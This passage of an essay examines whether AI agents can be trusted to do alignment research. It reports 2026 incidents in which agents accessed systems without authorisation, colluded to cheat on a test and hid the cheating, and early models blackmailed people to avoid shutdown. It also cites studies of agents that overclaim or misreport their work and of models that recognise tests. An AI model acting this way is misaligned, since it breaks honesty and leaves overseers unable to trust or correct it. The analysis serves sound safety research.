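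GPT-6.2 was also a second attempt, and a pass generally means less when a developer keeps trying until it gets one. This is less of a concern if OpenAI tested the second model in new ways. IT之家 reports that OpenAI now asks for stronger evidence of alignment throughout training, in the form of safety cases, and admits that this slows releases. OpenAI has also begun letting outside assessors examine its models and safeguards, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

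### Are AI researchers easier to pressure?

An AI agent may be biased when it judges a model that its developer wants to sell, even though it has no salary, shares or career to protect. Developers trained it partly on human approval, and it can sometimes infer from its instructions what result they hope for.

Deadlines may affect agents directly. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, tentatively advises against saying or implying that an agent should finish quickly, because agents sometimes use this as an excuse to stop early. Agents have also used budgets as an excuse, and some have claimed time constraints that didn't exist. A manager who adds a launch date to an agent's instructions could therefore unintentionally reduce how much testing it does.

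Agents are also sensitive to how people phrase a request. When Greenblatt asked an agent to look for issues, it took the request as a hint that an issue existed and repeatedly asked him where it was, although there was none. Another commenter on the Redwood Research post, who runs a software security company, found that an agent reported harmless features as flaws when it couldn't find a real flaw in a customer's code. A badly phrased request can therefore make findings too negative as well as too positive.

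Experiments also give some reason to expect agents to favour a user's hypothesis. When Miao, Pritchard and Zou gave agents opposite beliefs, the agents reached different results from the same data. In the August study by Chen and colleagues, agents trying to train failures out of other models had the least success with the tendency to give in to a user's mistaken belief. Neither experiment compared agents with human staff working to a deadline, and no other experiment seems to have done so.

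Some staff object in public. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of irresponsible behaviour. Singh's *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?* reports that Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, backed Coxon's warning and wrote that the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. An AI agent can't resign, and a developer that dislikes its answer can start another copy. As agents take over more of the research, fewer people will know enough about any one result to object to it.

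One advantage of agents is that a developer can control what they know. It can leave the launch date out of their instructions, whereas its staff can hardly avoid hearing about it. It can also tell half its agents that the company hopes the model will pass and the other half that it hopes the model will fail. Any difference between the two groups' results measures how much the developer's wishes affect the research.

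## Would deployment reveal flawed alignment work in time?

Even if every reviewer misses a flaw in alignment research, people may notice when a model built on that research misbehaves. Engineers in most fields find many of their mistakes this way, and optimists expect AI developers to do the same.

### The comparison with aviation

In *AI Alignment is the Default*, the economics blogger Nicholas Decker compares alignment to aviation safety. No grand theory explains why planes crash. When an engine fails from metal fatigue, regulators require inspections, and that kind of crash stops happening. Engineers also test in advance, build in redundancy and watch for warning signs, so they don't have to wait for crashes.

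Decker was criticising *AI 2040*, a proposal to pause AI development at a high level of capability, use the AI to research alignment, and only then continue. He doubts that researchers can align a system that doesn't exist yet. He points out that writers on LessWrong in the 2000s foresaw that AI might do things people don't want, but were wrong about how the technology would work. He expects that if somebody invents flying saucers, engineers will make them safe the same way they made planes safe.

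Aviation's record is encouraging. The first accident happened on the day of the first powered flights, and more than 89,000 have followed, according to an air-safety researcher writing in Gizmodo. Investigators tried to reconstruct each accident and find its causes, and manufacturers and airlines then acted on the findings.

AI developers may have some advantages over early aviators. Capability has mostly grown in steps, so each model is a trial run for the next. AI developers also have far more users. Suppose a fault appears once in a million conversations. A laboratory that runs 10,000 test conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing it, while ten million people who each have one conversation a day will together encounter it about ten times a day.

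*Alignment is not solved*, by Anthropic's Jan Leike, provides the best evidence that patching works. Among models from early 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended to hack test cases, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and most would blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Leike was nervous enough about this behavior to write an internal memo.

Anthropic measures such behaviour by having one AI put the model in a tempting scenario and another judge what the model does. On this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the models Anthropic released in May, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still. OpenAI's and Google's models improved at around the same time. The fixes were simple. For "agentic misalignment", which includes the blackmail, Anthropic added some training examples and prompts, and the rate fell to roughly zero and stayed there.

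This is a real success, and it didn't require a grand theory. But Leike calls the measure very imperfect, and Opus 4.5 also skipped parts of Ryan Greenblatt's replication without telling him. Anthropic had fixed the misbehaviour it was looking for, but not this. Leike also warns that developers are still working "on easy mode", because people can read and understand what today's models do. Once they can't, he expects the work to feel like improving a score on a test that nobody can inspect or fully trust.

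### What trial and error misses

Scott Alexander replied to Decker on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, with a thought experiment. Decker falls into Hell, where strong but slow-witted demons enslave him. They beat him whenever he makes a mistake or tries to escape, and after a while he does neither. The demons then decide to make a million copies of him with super-strength. When he asks how they will control the copies, the demons answer that beatings have worked so far and that they will deal with new problems as they arise.

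Alexander thinks this plan would obviously fail with people, because a captive may obey only while he is weaker than his captors. He asks whether AIs are more like planes, whose faults are random, or like people.

The story depends on an AI that hides what it wants, so it is mainly an argument about scheming. However, a fault can also go unseen until the model has an opportunity to show it, even if the model isn't scheming. A model that has never had access to other people's computers can't break into them, so its developers can't notice the tendency or train it away. One reader of Decker's essay raised the related problem that when developers train a model to behave well, they can't tell whether they have changed its goals or taught it what they expect to see.

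In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, John Wentworth looks more broadly at how trial and error could fail for alignment. He agrees that it works in most technical fields, but he concentrates on failure because he thinks humanity probably survives if it works for alignment. In one example, a software executive pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers stop reporting errors, so the dashboard improves while the software fails silently. Wentworth thinks training AI on human approval similarly teaches it to hide problems.

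Some harms also appear too slowly for tests to reveal. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and no laboratory test could have shown what decades of use would do to people. Other harms are missed because nobody asks the right question. Wentworth imagines someone who gets an AI to design a cheap fusion generator for the garage. The generator works perfectly, but the owner never thinks to ask whether it could easily be turned into a bomb.

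One objection is that organisations routinely hide problems from themselves, yet humanity has survived. Wentworth replies that with the abilities humans had in the twentieth century, it was hard to wipe out the species. People could learn from 89,000 aviation accidents because none of them ended aviation. Suppose a series of AI systems has ten serious faults, and each has a 90% chance of appearing first in a form that people can recover from. If the faults are independent, the chance that all ten do so is 35%, so disaster is still more likely than not.

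Bowkis and colleagues likewise argue that alignment lacks the safe feedback loops that other sciences rely on. They add that more capable systems have more ways to misbehave, so the list of things to test for keeps growing.

### Four steps and a deadline

Both sides could accept that trial and error works if it is fast enough. For deployment to correct a flaw in alignment research, the resulting fault has to appear, somebody has to recognise it, investigators have to trace it to the research behind it, and developers have to repair it. All of this has to happen before they deploy a system on which the fault does irreversible harm:

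time to appear + time to recognise + time to trace + time to repair < time until that system is deployed.

Suppose a developer relies on the flawed honesty test from earlier, in which the model recognised the format of the questions, and in January releases a model that sometimes lies. A customer catches a lie in March, but the support team files it as an ordinary mistake. In June a researcher notices a pattern, and a month later someone finds the problem with the test. Writing a better test and retraining the model takes until September. If the developer releases a model every three months, it has released two more by then, relying on the same test.

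That may be acceptable if none of those models can do irreversible harm. An eight-month delay that is harmless one year could be fatal in another, depending on what the models released during it can do. Faster AI research leaves less time before models can do irreversible harm. It may also speed up tracing and repair, but it can do little to speed up the discovery of a fault that appears only after years of use.

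### How long it took to notice the 2026 incidents

In June 2026, an experimental OpenAI model opened non-public files on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, while answering a research question about public spending on medicines. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* dates this to 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, within 54 days, and emailed the responsible government agency on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. OpenAI said it had spent the last four weeks of that period "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The government's own systems had not detected the breach.

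OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records. Its email also said there was no evidence of access to credentials, but its statement later that month, as reported in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. OpenAI's first account therefore seems to have been incomplete, even though it had already found the incident.

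The intrusion at Hugging Face, on 11 and 12 July, was much more conspicuous, but OpenAI still missed early signs of it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in May an internal team saw agents leaving one another messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day but didn't realise until 20 July that its own agents were responsible.

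A third group of OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language wiki for programmers. The Hindustan Times, citing Reuters, reports that they had been active since May and that nobody outside OpenAI noticed for three months. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the company had known for weeks before the story appeared on 4 September. OpenAI says it has disclosed relevant incidents.

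| Incident | Began | OpenAI recognised it | Outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September, from OpenAI |
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | By 16 July, from Hugging Face's own detection |
| German wiki | May | Reportedly some weeks before 4 September | About three months after it began |

Much of this supports the optimistic view. People discovered these failures, OpenAI paused some of its work, and none of the harm seems to have been irreversible. OpenAI also traced part of the problem to its training, which had sometimes rewarded agents for working around broken tools. It now plans to alert staff within 30 minutes and to pause work automatically if a problem stays unresolved, according to CyberScoop. But the repair was incomplete, since another model in training got limited internet access on 20 September.

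Hanania (2026), in *What if We're Already “Solving” Alignment?*, compares these incidents to crash-testing cars without seatbelts or airbags, and argues that the dangers of new technologies usually become apparent quickly. OpenAI's own tests give him some support. CyberScoop reports that a model's tendency to break into computer systems can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with ChatGPT's normal settings and instructions. But alignment research agents work inside the company, where these failures occurred and where there aren't millions of customers to notice a fault.

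Alexander sees the Hugging Face incident as evidence that AIs resemble people more than planes. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately cooperated to cheat on a test, and some tried to hide the cheating because they expected somebody to read their records. These faults were not random or independent. But the agents were trying to get a good score, not waiting for a chance to overthrow anyone, and some objected on ethical grounds. The incident is therefore better evidence against the comparison with planes than for the comparison with captives.

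The Medicare case in June is more relevant to undetected errors, because nothing drew attention to it at the time. OpenAI found it only because the attack on Hugging Face in July prompted a review of billions of earlier runs. The review also found activity affecting three other Australian public bodies.

Even the quiet incident was fairly easy to recognise once somebody looked, because investigators know what unauthorised access is. A mistaken research conclusion has no visible victim and breaks no rule that investigators could check by searching the logs, so the three incidents are little help in estimating how long such a mistake would go unnoticed.

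### Getting the feedback earlier

Developers can try to expose faults while they are still harmless. In a staged deployment, a developer might release a model first to a few trusted testers, then to some customers and finally to everyone, or give it little access to other systems at first and gradually add more. If something goes wrong at one stage, the developer can stop before the next.

Each stage has to last long enough for people to notice a fault. OpenAI took up to 54 days to recognise the Medicare incident, and it understood the Hugging Face attack only in July, nearly two months after staff saw signs in May. A two-week stage could have ended with no fault recorded in either case.

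A deployment stage also reveals only the faults that the model has a chance to show. A model's behavior during a month without access to a company's servers is weak evidence of what it will do once it has that access. Adding powers one at a time makes each step smaller, but at some point the developer has to grant a dangerous power for the first time. Withdrawing a model doesn't remove the research it has already produced, which the developer may already have used to build its successor.

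Deliberate tests can supply some of the missing opportunities. A developer can give a model fake credentials, or false evidence of a coming shutdown, and see what it does. These tests are less useful if the model recognises them. Suppose an unsafe model recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well only in those. Twenty tests would still catch it 88% of the time if it recognised each one independently, but they would never catch it if all 20 shared a clue that it recognised.

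Some evidence suggests that test recognition does not explain the recent improvement. While developing Opus 4.5, Anthropic removed a set of training data that had made the model much more likely to recognise tests. The final model was less likely to recognise them and behaved better, though other parts of the training may also have changed. Leike's best guess is that recognition played a fairly minor role, but he doesn't claim to know about other companies' models.

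Making models believe that someone is always watching may not make them behave well in real use. METR found that the Hugging Face agents wrongly believed someone would review their records for cheating, and this belief had led them to hide the cheating instead of stopping.

A developer could also measure how long it takes to find and fix a flaw after release. It could secretly plant one in alignment research on a model too weak to do harm, release the model to a small group, and count the days until somebody noticed the problem, traced its cause and fixed it. If that took five months and a much more capable model was due in three, the developer would have to find such flaws before release.

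## Will more capable models produce fewer undetected errors?

A more capable model will probably make fewer errors on the same tasks. But reviewers might catch a smaller share of the errors that remain, and each undetected error might do more harm.

### Errors made, errors caught and harm done

Let e be the share of results that contain a serious error, d the detection rate, and h the average harm from an error that nobody catches. The expected harm from N results is then

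N × e × (1 − d) × h.

People who say that models are becoming more reliable usually mean that e is falling. Suppose a new model cuts e from 20% to 5%, but its errors are subtler, so d falls from 80% to 20%.

| Per 1,000 results | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors made | 200 | 50 |
| Errors caught | 160 | 10 |
| Errors not caught | 40 | 40 |

With both models, 4% of results contain undetected errors. But the number of errors the review team catches falls from 160 to 10, so the team could easily conclude that the new model is 16 times as reliable. If it then delegates 5,000 results instead of 1,000, it will rely on 200 results with undetected errors instead of 40.

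Where review is already poor, a large fall in the error rate is bound to help, even if reviewers catch a smaller share of the remaining errors, as long as the amount of work and the stakes stay the same. Reviewers who catch only 30% of errors, as the *BMJ*'s did, miss 70 in every 100. If a new model makes half as many errors, they can miss at most 50, even if they catch none.

Undetected errors will probably do more harm as models are given more autonomy. Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos Preview described the model as the company's best-aligned release, but also as more capable and used more autonomously than any earlier model. A wrong conclusion does more harm when an agent acts on it before a person has read it.

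Developers also give better models harder work. Since models misbehave most near the limit of their ability, a fair comparison of two models needs both a fixed set of tasks and a set that gets harder as the models improve.

### Is slop just what weak AI produces?

Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, has argued for research aimed specifically at making AI less sloppy. One critic replied that an AI that produces slop is almost the same thing as an AI that doesn't work very well, so ordinary progress should fix it. The critic also questioned whether such an AI could improve itself into a superintelligence, reasoning that if its safety ideas sound good but don't work, its ideas for building a more powerful AI should have the same problem.

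Demski answers that the two kinds of idea get different feedback. A developer can quickly test whether proposed changes to training improve a model's scores, and keep the few that do. It is much harder to test what a change will do in the long run. An AI could therefore be very good at everything with quick feedback and suddenly get much worse beyond that, which Demski compares to a cliff. People see the AI succeed at whatever they can test and assume it will succeed at the rest, and the AI may not notice the drop either.

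Demski once watched a developer try a tool that builds a whole application from a written request. The developer called it magic, but lost enthusiasm over the next few hours and decided that the tool mostly worked on the simple examples people try first. Demski expects later tools to stay impressive for days or weeks, and eventually for months or years, before anyone finds their flaws.

John Wentworth's argument about biased graders predicts much the same gap. If he and Demski are right, new records in mathematics and programming, where checking is easiest, are weak evidence about alignment research.

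The critic's argument is still partly right, because skills do transfer between fields. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt*, Greenblatt said he expects training on small, scored AI research tasks to carry over to real AI research in a way that is "pretty good, but not amazing". He thinks current models already match people who are mediocre at machine learning research, rather than being narrow savants, and that their taste and intuition are improving. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, was more doubtful about work that is harder to verify, since AI has settled many specific mathematical questions but hasn't come up with anything like group theory. Greenblatt replied that founding group theory was among the greatest achievements in mathematics, and that models are moving steadily in that direction.

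However, Greenblatt thinks AI research is unusually easy to train on. A researcher trying to make a model reach a given level of performance twice as fast can measure partial progress, but someone trying to find out whether a model would betray its developers has no comparable measure.

### Will customers' demands fix it?

Customers don't want agents that claim to have finished when they haven't, and companies also need reliable agents to automate their own research. Greenblatt's post for Redwood Research accepts that these incentives will help. How much they help safety research depends on how companies respond, and he describes four possibilities:

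- Companies might collect better training data for the AI research tasks that are fairly easy to check. Safety research that is hard to check might not improve much.
- They might make agents extremely good at raising easily measured scores and find that this is enough to automate AI research, which wouldn't help hard-to-check safety work at all.
- They might find better ways to supervise tasks on which people mostly agree. Parts of safety research would benefit, but not enough to justify handing all of it over.
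- They might develop training methods whose effects generalise broadly. Greenblatt thinks this would mostly or fully solve the problem if the models aren't scheming.

A company under commercial pressure has no strong reason to prefer the fourth. The first two are probably easier, and they would leave a developer with agents that do excellent work on capabilities and poor work on the hardest safety questions. In April, Greenblatt had the impression that models' ability to make their work look good was already improving faster than their ability to do good work, especially on tasks that are hard to check, though he has no measurements of this.

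### What later models have done

Results are mixed for errors that can be checked against an answer key. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model is more accurate overall than Opus 4.8 but states slightly more false facts. This can happen if a model declines fewer questions. Suppose the old model answers 80 out of 100 questions and gets 20 wrong, while the new one answers 92 and gets 22 wrong. The new model gives 70 right answers instead of 60, but also two more wrong ones. Anthropic also found "a surprising number of cases" in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

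Most benchmarks reward this kind of guessing because they score a wrong answer the same as "I don't know". IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations* describes an OpenAI test in which the o4-mini model looked more accurate than a small GPT-5 model. But o4-mini guessed far more often instead of declining to answer. It was wrong 75% of the time, more often than the GPT-5 model.

Other comparisons look better. Anthropic says that Claude Sonnet 5 is markedly less prone to hallucination and sycophancy than Sonnet 4.6. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that larger models are better calibrated than smaller ones from the same generation, but that newer models aren't always better than older ones. The worst-calibrated model it tested, by a wide margin, was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's most recent.

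Good calibration may not help a reviewer much. A model that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which answers to check. For that, the model must be less confident when it is wrong. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) measured both properties. Most of the models it tested in June were overconfident, by up to 29 percentage points, whereas in July GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy. But Sol was only 8.5 points more confident when it was right than when it was wrong, and the best model's gap was 12.4 points. Both gaps were larger than any June model's. Judging portraits is very different from doing research, so the result mainly shows that the two properties can improve at different rates.

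The most relevant new data concern agents that claim to have done work they haven't. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on five jobs, such as auditing the security of a billing service or checking a collection of mathematical proofs. Each job required the agent to review a set of files, all of which fitted within the model's memory, and report how it had done so. The researchers counted a file as covered if the agent saw even one line unique to that file.

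Agents left at least one file completely unread in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, the report was misleading because it either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap.

| Model | Covered every file | Misleading report, among incomplete runs | Misleading report, among all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 83% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59% | 36% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 75% | 40% |
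| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22% | 96% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18% | 90% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 95% | 56% |

Fable 5 and Sol, the strongest models in the two families, covered every file nearly twice as often as Sonnet 5 and Luna. This accounts for most of the fall in misleading reports among all runs. When the stronger models didn't finish, they were still likely to hide it, and Smyth and colleagues found no effect of capability on that rate in either family. So the stronger models made fewer errors of this kind, but the remaining errors weren't much easier for a user to notice.

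Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that covered every file.

OpenAI had already tried to fix this behaviour by training its earlier o3 model on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. OpenAI says this reduced o3's false claims about its own actions. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 94% of their incomplete runs. The tasks in the experiment were feasible but tedious, so the earlier fix may have worked only on the kind of task OpenAI used in training.

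These rates don't apply to agents' work in general. Smyth and colleagues designed the jobs to be demanding, because simpler ones didn't reliably bring out the behaviour. They also tested only one generation of each model family, so they can't say whether overclaiming has become more or less common over time.

Cheating doesn't seem to decline with capability either. The UK's AI Security Institute ran 475 tests on each of five leading models, and all five cheated, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). More capable models were neither more nor less likely to cheat, and the institute thinks the rate depends more on how developers trained a model. When asked, the models both identified what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. NDTV's *Leading AI Models Cheat But Don't See It As Wrongdoing* adds that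 they often admitted the act. Asking an agent about its work may therefore reveal what it did, but a reviewer would be unwise to rely on its opinion of whether that was acceptable.

If a future model is seen to cheat much less, that will be hard to interpret, because either e or d could have fallen. METR recorded a higher cheating rate for GPT-5.6 Sol than for any other publicly released model it had tested. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that METR was somewhat reassured by how obvious the cheating was, since this suggested that people would also notice more serious problems. METR warned that a much better-behaved model could be more worrying, because it might have learned to evade detection.

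### Can better models review the work?

A more capable model should also be a better reviewer, which would raise d. In Smyth and colleagues' experiment, agents reported 83% of the planted defects when they had read all the lines needed to identify them, and only 2% when they hadn't. Agents therefore missed many defects because they hadn't read enough, which more computing power or better instructions might fix. There is also some evidence that models are getting better at judging. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested a method that gets AI judges to state their confidence more accurately. The method made older models' verdicts significantly less accurate, but flagship models released since mid-2025 kept their accuracy.

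Greenblatt noticed a problem that better judgement alone may not solve. Some of his automated projects ran periodic reviews to decide what to work on next. When he later had another AI review one of these projects, that AI seemed to judge its quality somewhat less well than usual. He presumes that the agents had in effect optimised their work to satisfy the periodic reviews, which also helped it satisfy the later one. If so, a better reviewer loses some of its advantage once agents use it to improve their work. The agents and the reviewer may also improve together, and more capable models tend to make more similar mistakes.

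### Greenblatt's forecasts so far

In April 2026 Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that within a year the behaviour he had described would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer one of the top few obstacles to getting useful work from AI. He gave about a 45% chance that it would be virtually eliminated.

Both forecasts are about tasks that are as difficult for the new models as his tasks were for the old ones. The tasks must also be as hard to check, give the agent as much autonomy relative to its ability, and be as far from the uses that Anthropic has in mind. A new model that easily completes his old projects would therefore not be enough to confirm either forecast. He was more confident that agents would stop quitting early for no good reason than that they would stop overselling their work.

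The year runs until April 2027, so nobody can score the forecasts yet. The evidence so far makes the 45% look too high. Fable 5 and Sol both came out after the forecast, and each left files unread in more than half of its runs. These jobs are also easier to check than much of what Greenblatt had in mind, because a program could check from the records whether an agent had opened a file. Colliander (2026) reports in *Avslöjandet* that in September OpenAI disclosed six cases from the previous half-year in which models had, among other things, made up figures and hidden mistakes. Six selected cases can't establish a rate, but they show that the problem hadn't gone away. OpenAI's November model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of its reports.

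The 70% forecast is harder to judge. It would come true if agents still oversold their work but other problems had become bigger obstacles. Opus 5 did better on Anthropic's automated audit of behaviour than any earlier Claude model, and its lower rate of misleading reports in the table is also encouraging. But no published test seems to have repeated Greenblatt's kind of project with each new model, which is what checking his forecasts would require.

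Greenblatt also thinks it very likely, though he gives no number, that similar behaviour will persist on tasks that are very difficult to check. On these tasks, experts often disagree, no program can test the answer, and checking the work may not be much easier than doing it. He expects the same, with less confidence, on tasks that are only quite hard to check. The results above cannot test these predictions, because they all relied on an answer key or a record of what the agent had done.

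If he is right about both the improvement and the exception, developers could end up much like the team in the first example. As they saw errors disappear from the work they can check, they would become more willing to rely on the rest.

### Teaching models to check themselves

Demski would rather work on the exception directly, by making AI better at noticing when it doesn't know something. He thinks training has made models convincing faster than it has made them truthful, and in his experience the newer "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, haven't reversed this. He would find an AI that replies "I don't know" when asked how to align its successor much more useful than one that gives a persuasive wrong answer.

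The critic thinks the difference hardly matters, because companies will build the successor either way. Demski concedes that his case depends on whether they would. If the leading companies are confident enough to go ahead even when their own AI doesn't think it is safe, he would want to share almost no ideas with them that could make AI more capable.

A related proposal from 2026 is to give models more human-like metacognition, the skills people use to monitor their own thinking. A model might estimate how sure it is of a conclusion, work out what a task requires before starting, or stop to summarise its evidence before spending more money on computing. One commenter expected this to reduce slop significantly in coding but only slightly in conversation, where people often reward a pleasing answer. The proposal's author agreed that chatbots would still have an incentive to please, but expects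 correct answers to matter more than flattering ones for AI that replaces workers. The author also thinks many metacognitive skills are general enough to help with questions such as how hard alignment is.

Self-checking can only use information that the model has. Greenblatt says he virtually never sees an AI volunteer that it may have done a bad job, yet the same models often identify a flaw when he asks about one. Training could plausibly get them to mention such flaws unprompted, which would raise d with little effort. It would help much less with mistakes that a model can't recognise. The modest difference in confidence between right and wrong answers in the portrait study suggests that models can't recognise many of their mistakes, at least on that task.

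The main objection to this research is that it would also speed up the development of dangerous AI, since an AI that notices its own mistakes is better at almost everything, including designing more powerful AI. Demski agrees that it probably would. Another commenter, trying to restate Demski's case, had in mind work that would bring useful safety capabilities three days closer for every day it brought dangerous ones closer. Demski's critic thinks the ratio is one to one, because the ability to understand complicated subjects correctly is the main thing AI still needs before it becomes dangerous.

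Suppose that dangerous AI is 300 days away and the AI help needed to make it safe is 400 days away. At the commenter's ratio of three to one, 50 such pieces of research would bring the help 150 days closer and dangerous AI 50 days closer, so both would be 250 days away. At the critic's ratio, the gap would still be 100 days after any amount of research, and people would have less time to do anything else about it.

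Demski considers this way of counting too simple, because disaster would follow from many separate mistakes and better self-checking would make each of them less likely. He compares the choice to giving magic shoes to a reckless teenager who runs around near cliffs. The shoes make the teenager faster, but also more observant and wiser, so someone who mainly wants the teenager to reach adulthood might hand them over. The comparison works only if the gain in wisdom outweighs the gain in speed, which his critic disputes.

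Greenblatt thinks companies will probably fix much of the sloppiness in software engineering for their own reasons, so he recommends that safety researchers concentrate on conceptual work that is very hard to check, where commercial pressure is weakest. He expects this to require tests of how well AI does such work, and those tests will be difficult to build.

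## Can delegation be limited to work that can be checked?

A developer could give agents only the research that people can check and keep the rest for human researchers. Agents would write code, run experiments and prove theorems, and people would decide what the results meant. This is probably the best practical answer to the worry about undetected errors. How much it helps depends on how much alignment research people can really check.

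### Carlsmith's plan

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" research, people mainly check whether a metric improved. In "normal science", they ask fuzzier questions, such as whether a hypothesis fits the data, but they can run another experiment or check the mathematics. In "conceptual research", they can't do either before they need an answer, so they have to rely on thinking and argument. Carlsmith's examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate, where people have found it much harder to agree than in the sciences.

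Whether Carlsmith counts work as conceptual research depends on how people can test it, not on how much thought it took. Einstein's relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it isn't conceptual research by this standard, because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics.

Carlsmith considers a lot of alignment research to be normal science, such as the finding that models trained to write insecure code become misaligned in other ways. He thinks conditions for this research are unusually good because researchers can look inside their models and run experiments at computer speed. Other alignment work is conceptual, such as identifying new threats, writing safety cases and criticising methods that nobody can test yet.

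Carlsmith's plan is to automate the empirical work first and use it to improve how people evaluate conceptual work. Agents could run huge numbers of experiments on ways of helping people judge hard questions, and on how models' behaviour carries over from one task to another. Developers don't need to do much physics to build an AI that can do physics, and Carlsmith is "cautiously optimistic" that they can likewise build an alignment MVP without major conceptual advances. He accepts that the safety case for this MVP would still be partly conceptual, so people would have to make at least one hard judgement before they could delegate such judgements.

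A commenter on Carlsmith's essay objected that normal science also depends heavily on conceptual progress. The commenter had found very different figures for how quickly the brain reabsorbs certain neurotransmitters. More measurements won't resolve a disagreement like that until someone works out whether the experiments measured the same thing.

### Mistakes in experiments, metrics and models

*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) distinguishes empirical research, which involves designing and running experiments for a given aim, from conceptual research, which involves working out what the aim should be and how to measure it. The third type, direct alignment work, involves making a particular system more aligned, for example by auditing its training data or supervising it during training.

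Cotton-Barratt classes designing benchmarks as conceptual work, although in practice it is often the hardest part of empirical research. On this view, agents could automate almost everything else about experiments while people still had no reliable way to choose what to measure. He sees no need to speed up the automation of empirical work, because it requires much the same abilities as automated capabilities research and will probably arrive anyway. He would rather people worked on giving the agents better metrics to optimize.

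He notes that subtle misalignment in the agents could do different amounts of damage in the three types of work, and the same is true of ordinary mistakes. Another team may find a mistake in an experiment by repeating the experiment, but this won't reveal a mistake in a metric that both teams use. In direct alignment work, the mistake goes into the model. For example, an agent that grades training answers might slightly prefer a confident answer to "I don't know". Each grade would look reasonable, there would be no paper for anyone to review, and the next model would learn to give confident answers when it should say "I don't know".

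Limiting agents to work that can be scored could backfire. Cotton-Barratt points out that developers might be better at making a system aligned than at measuring whether it is. If so, training a model to raise the best available metric could give a worse result than following the developers' best guess about how to train it.

### Leike and Pfau

Jan Leike is more optimistic, arguing in *Alignment is not solved* that many areas of alignment already have a usable metric. Researchers can measure weak-to-strong supervision by the share of the performance gap recovered, production models by automated audits, and AI control by automated attacks. In other areas, they could write a scoring guide, let agents optimise against it, and close loopholes until the agents produce something interesting. One reader objected that people can calculate the share of the gap recovered, but it doesn't capture the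 hard problem they are trying to study.

Leike also expects alignment researchers to understand the work of human-level agents, because it is in their own field. Evan Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* explains that developers have a ground truth when a person can read a record of what a model did and tell whether something is wrong. They can then fix the problems they find, but they lose this ground truth once the model does things too complex for them to understand. But people can miss mistakes even in work they can read, as the trial with the *BMJ*'s reviewers showed.

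Leike's third argument is about research taste, the ability to judge which ideas are worth pursuing. He admits that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, even though its research on scalable oversight (methods that help people judge work they couldn't judge unaided) focused on them for much of 2025. But agents can make up for poor taste by trying many ideas, including ones a better researcher would skip. People can then filter the findings and have agents replicate the most interesting ones many times. If that fails, agents can still do the engineering. Leike says decisions based on taste take up only a very small fraction of researchers' time.

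Jacob Pfau, who with Bowkis and others wrote the paper on undetected errors, replied in the comments that people can trust science because different groups make different mistakes and criticise one another, not because individual scientists have great judgement. Research by one model, or a few similar ones, loses much of that protection. He also argued that nobody can separate the judgement from the "crisp" work. An agent writing code decides how to organise it, what to plot and which patterns to mention, and people can't realistically double-check every such decision.

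Leike agreed that shared errors are a concern, but he expects people to keep evaluating the important results for a while and to correct the errors through their instructions to the agents. He thinks most of the small judgements don't matter much. Pfau also worried that models' judgement would get worse as they moved beyond the work humans have done. Leike answered that reaching human level doesn't require going far beyond it, and that developers can collect data from alignment researchers to get there. Pfau's concern is partly that an agent that produces many papers' worth of work in a week may develop a sense of what is promising that people can't follow. Developers would then have to trust it or give up much of the productivity.

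Both could be right about the small judgements. Suppose a project involves 200 of them and only ten matter. If an agent gets each of those ten wrong 5% of the time, independently, about 40% of such projects will contain at least one mistake that matters. A reviewer who knew which ten mattered could check them quickly, but identifying them also requires judgement.

### One honesty benchmark, step by step

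Suppose an agent has to raise a model's score on an honesty benchmark, and raises it from 70% to 90%. The table shows what we can conclude from this increase.

| Step | What the score settles | What someone still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
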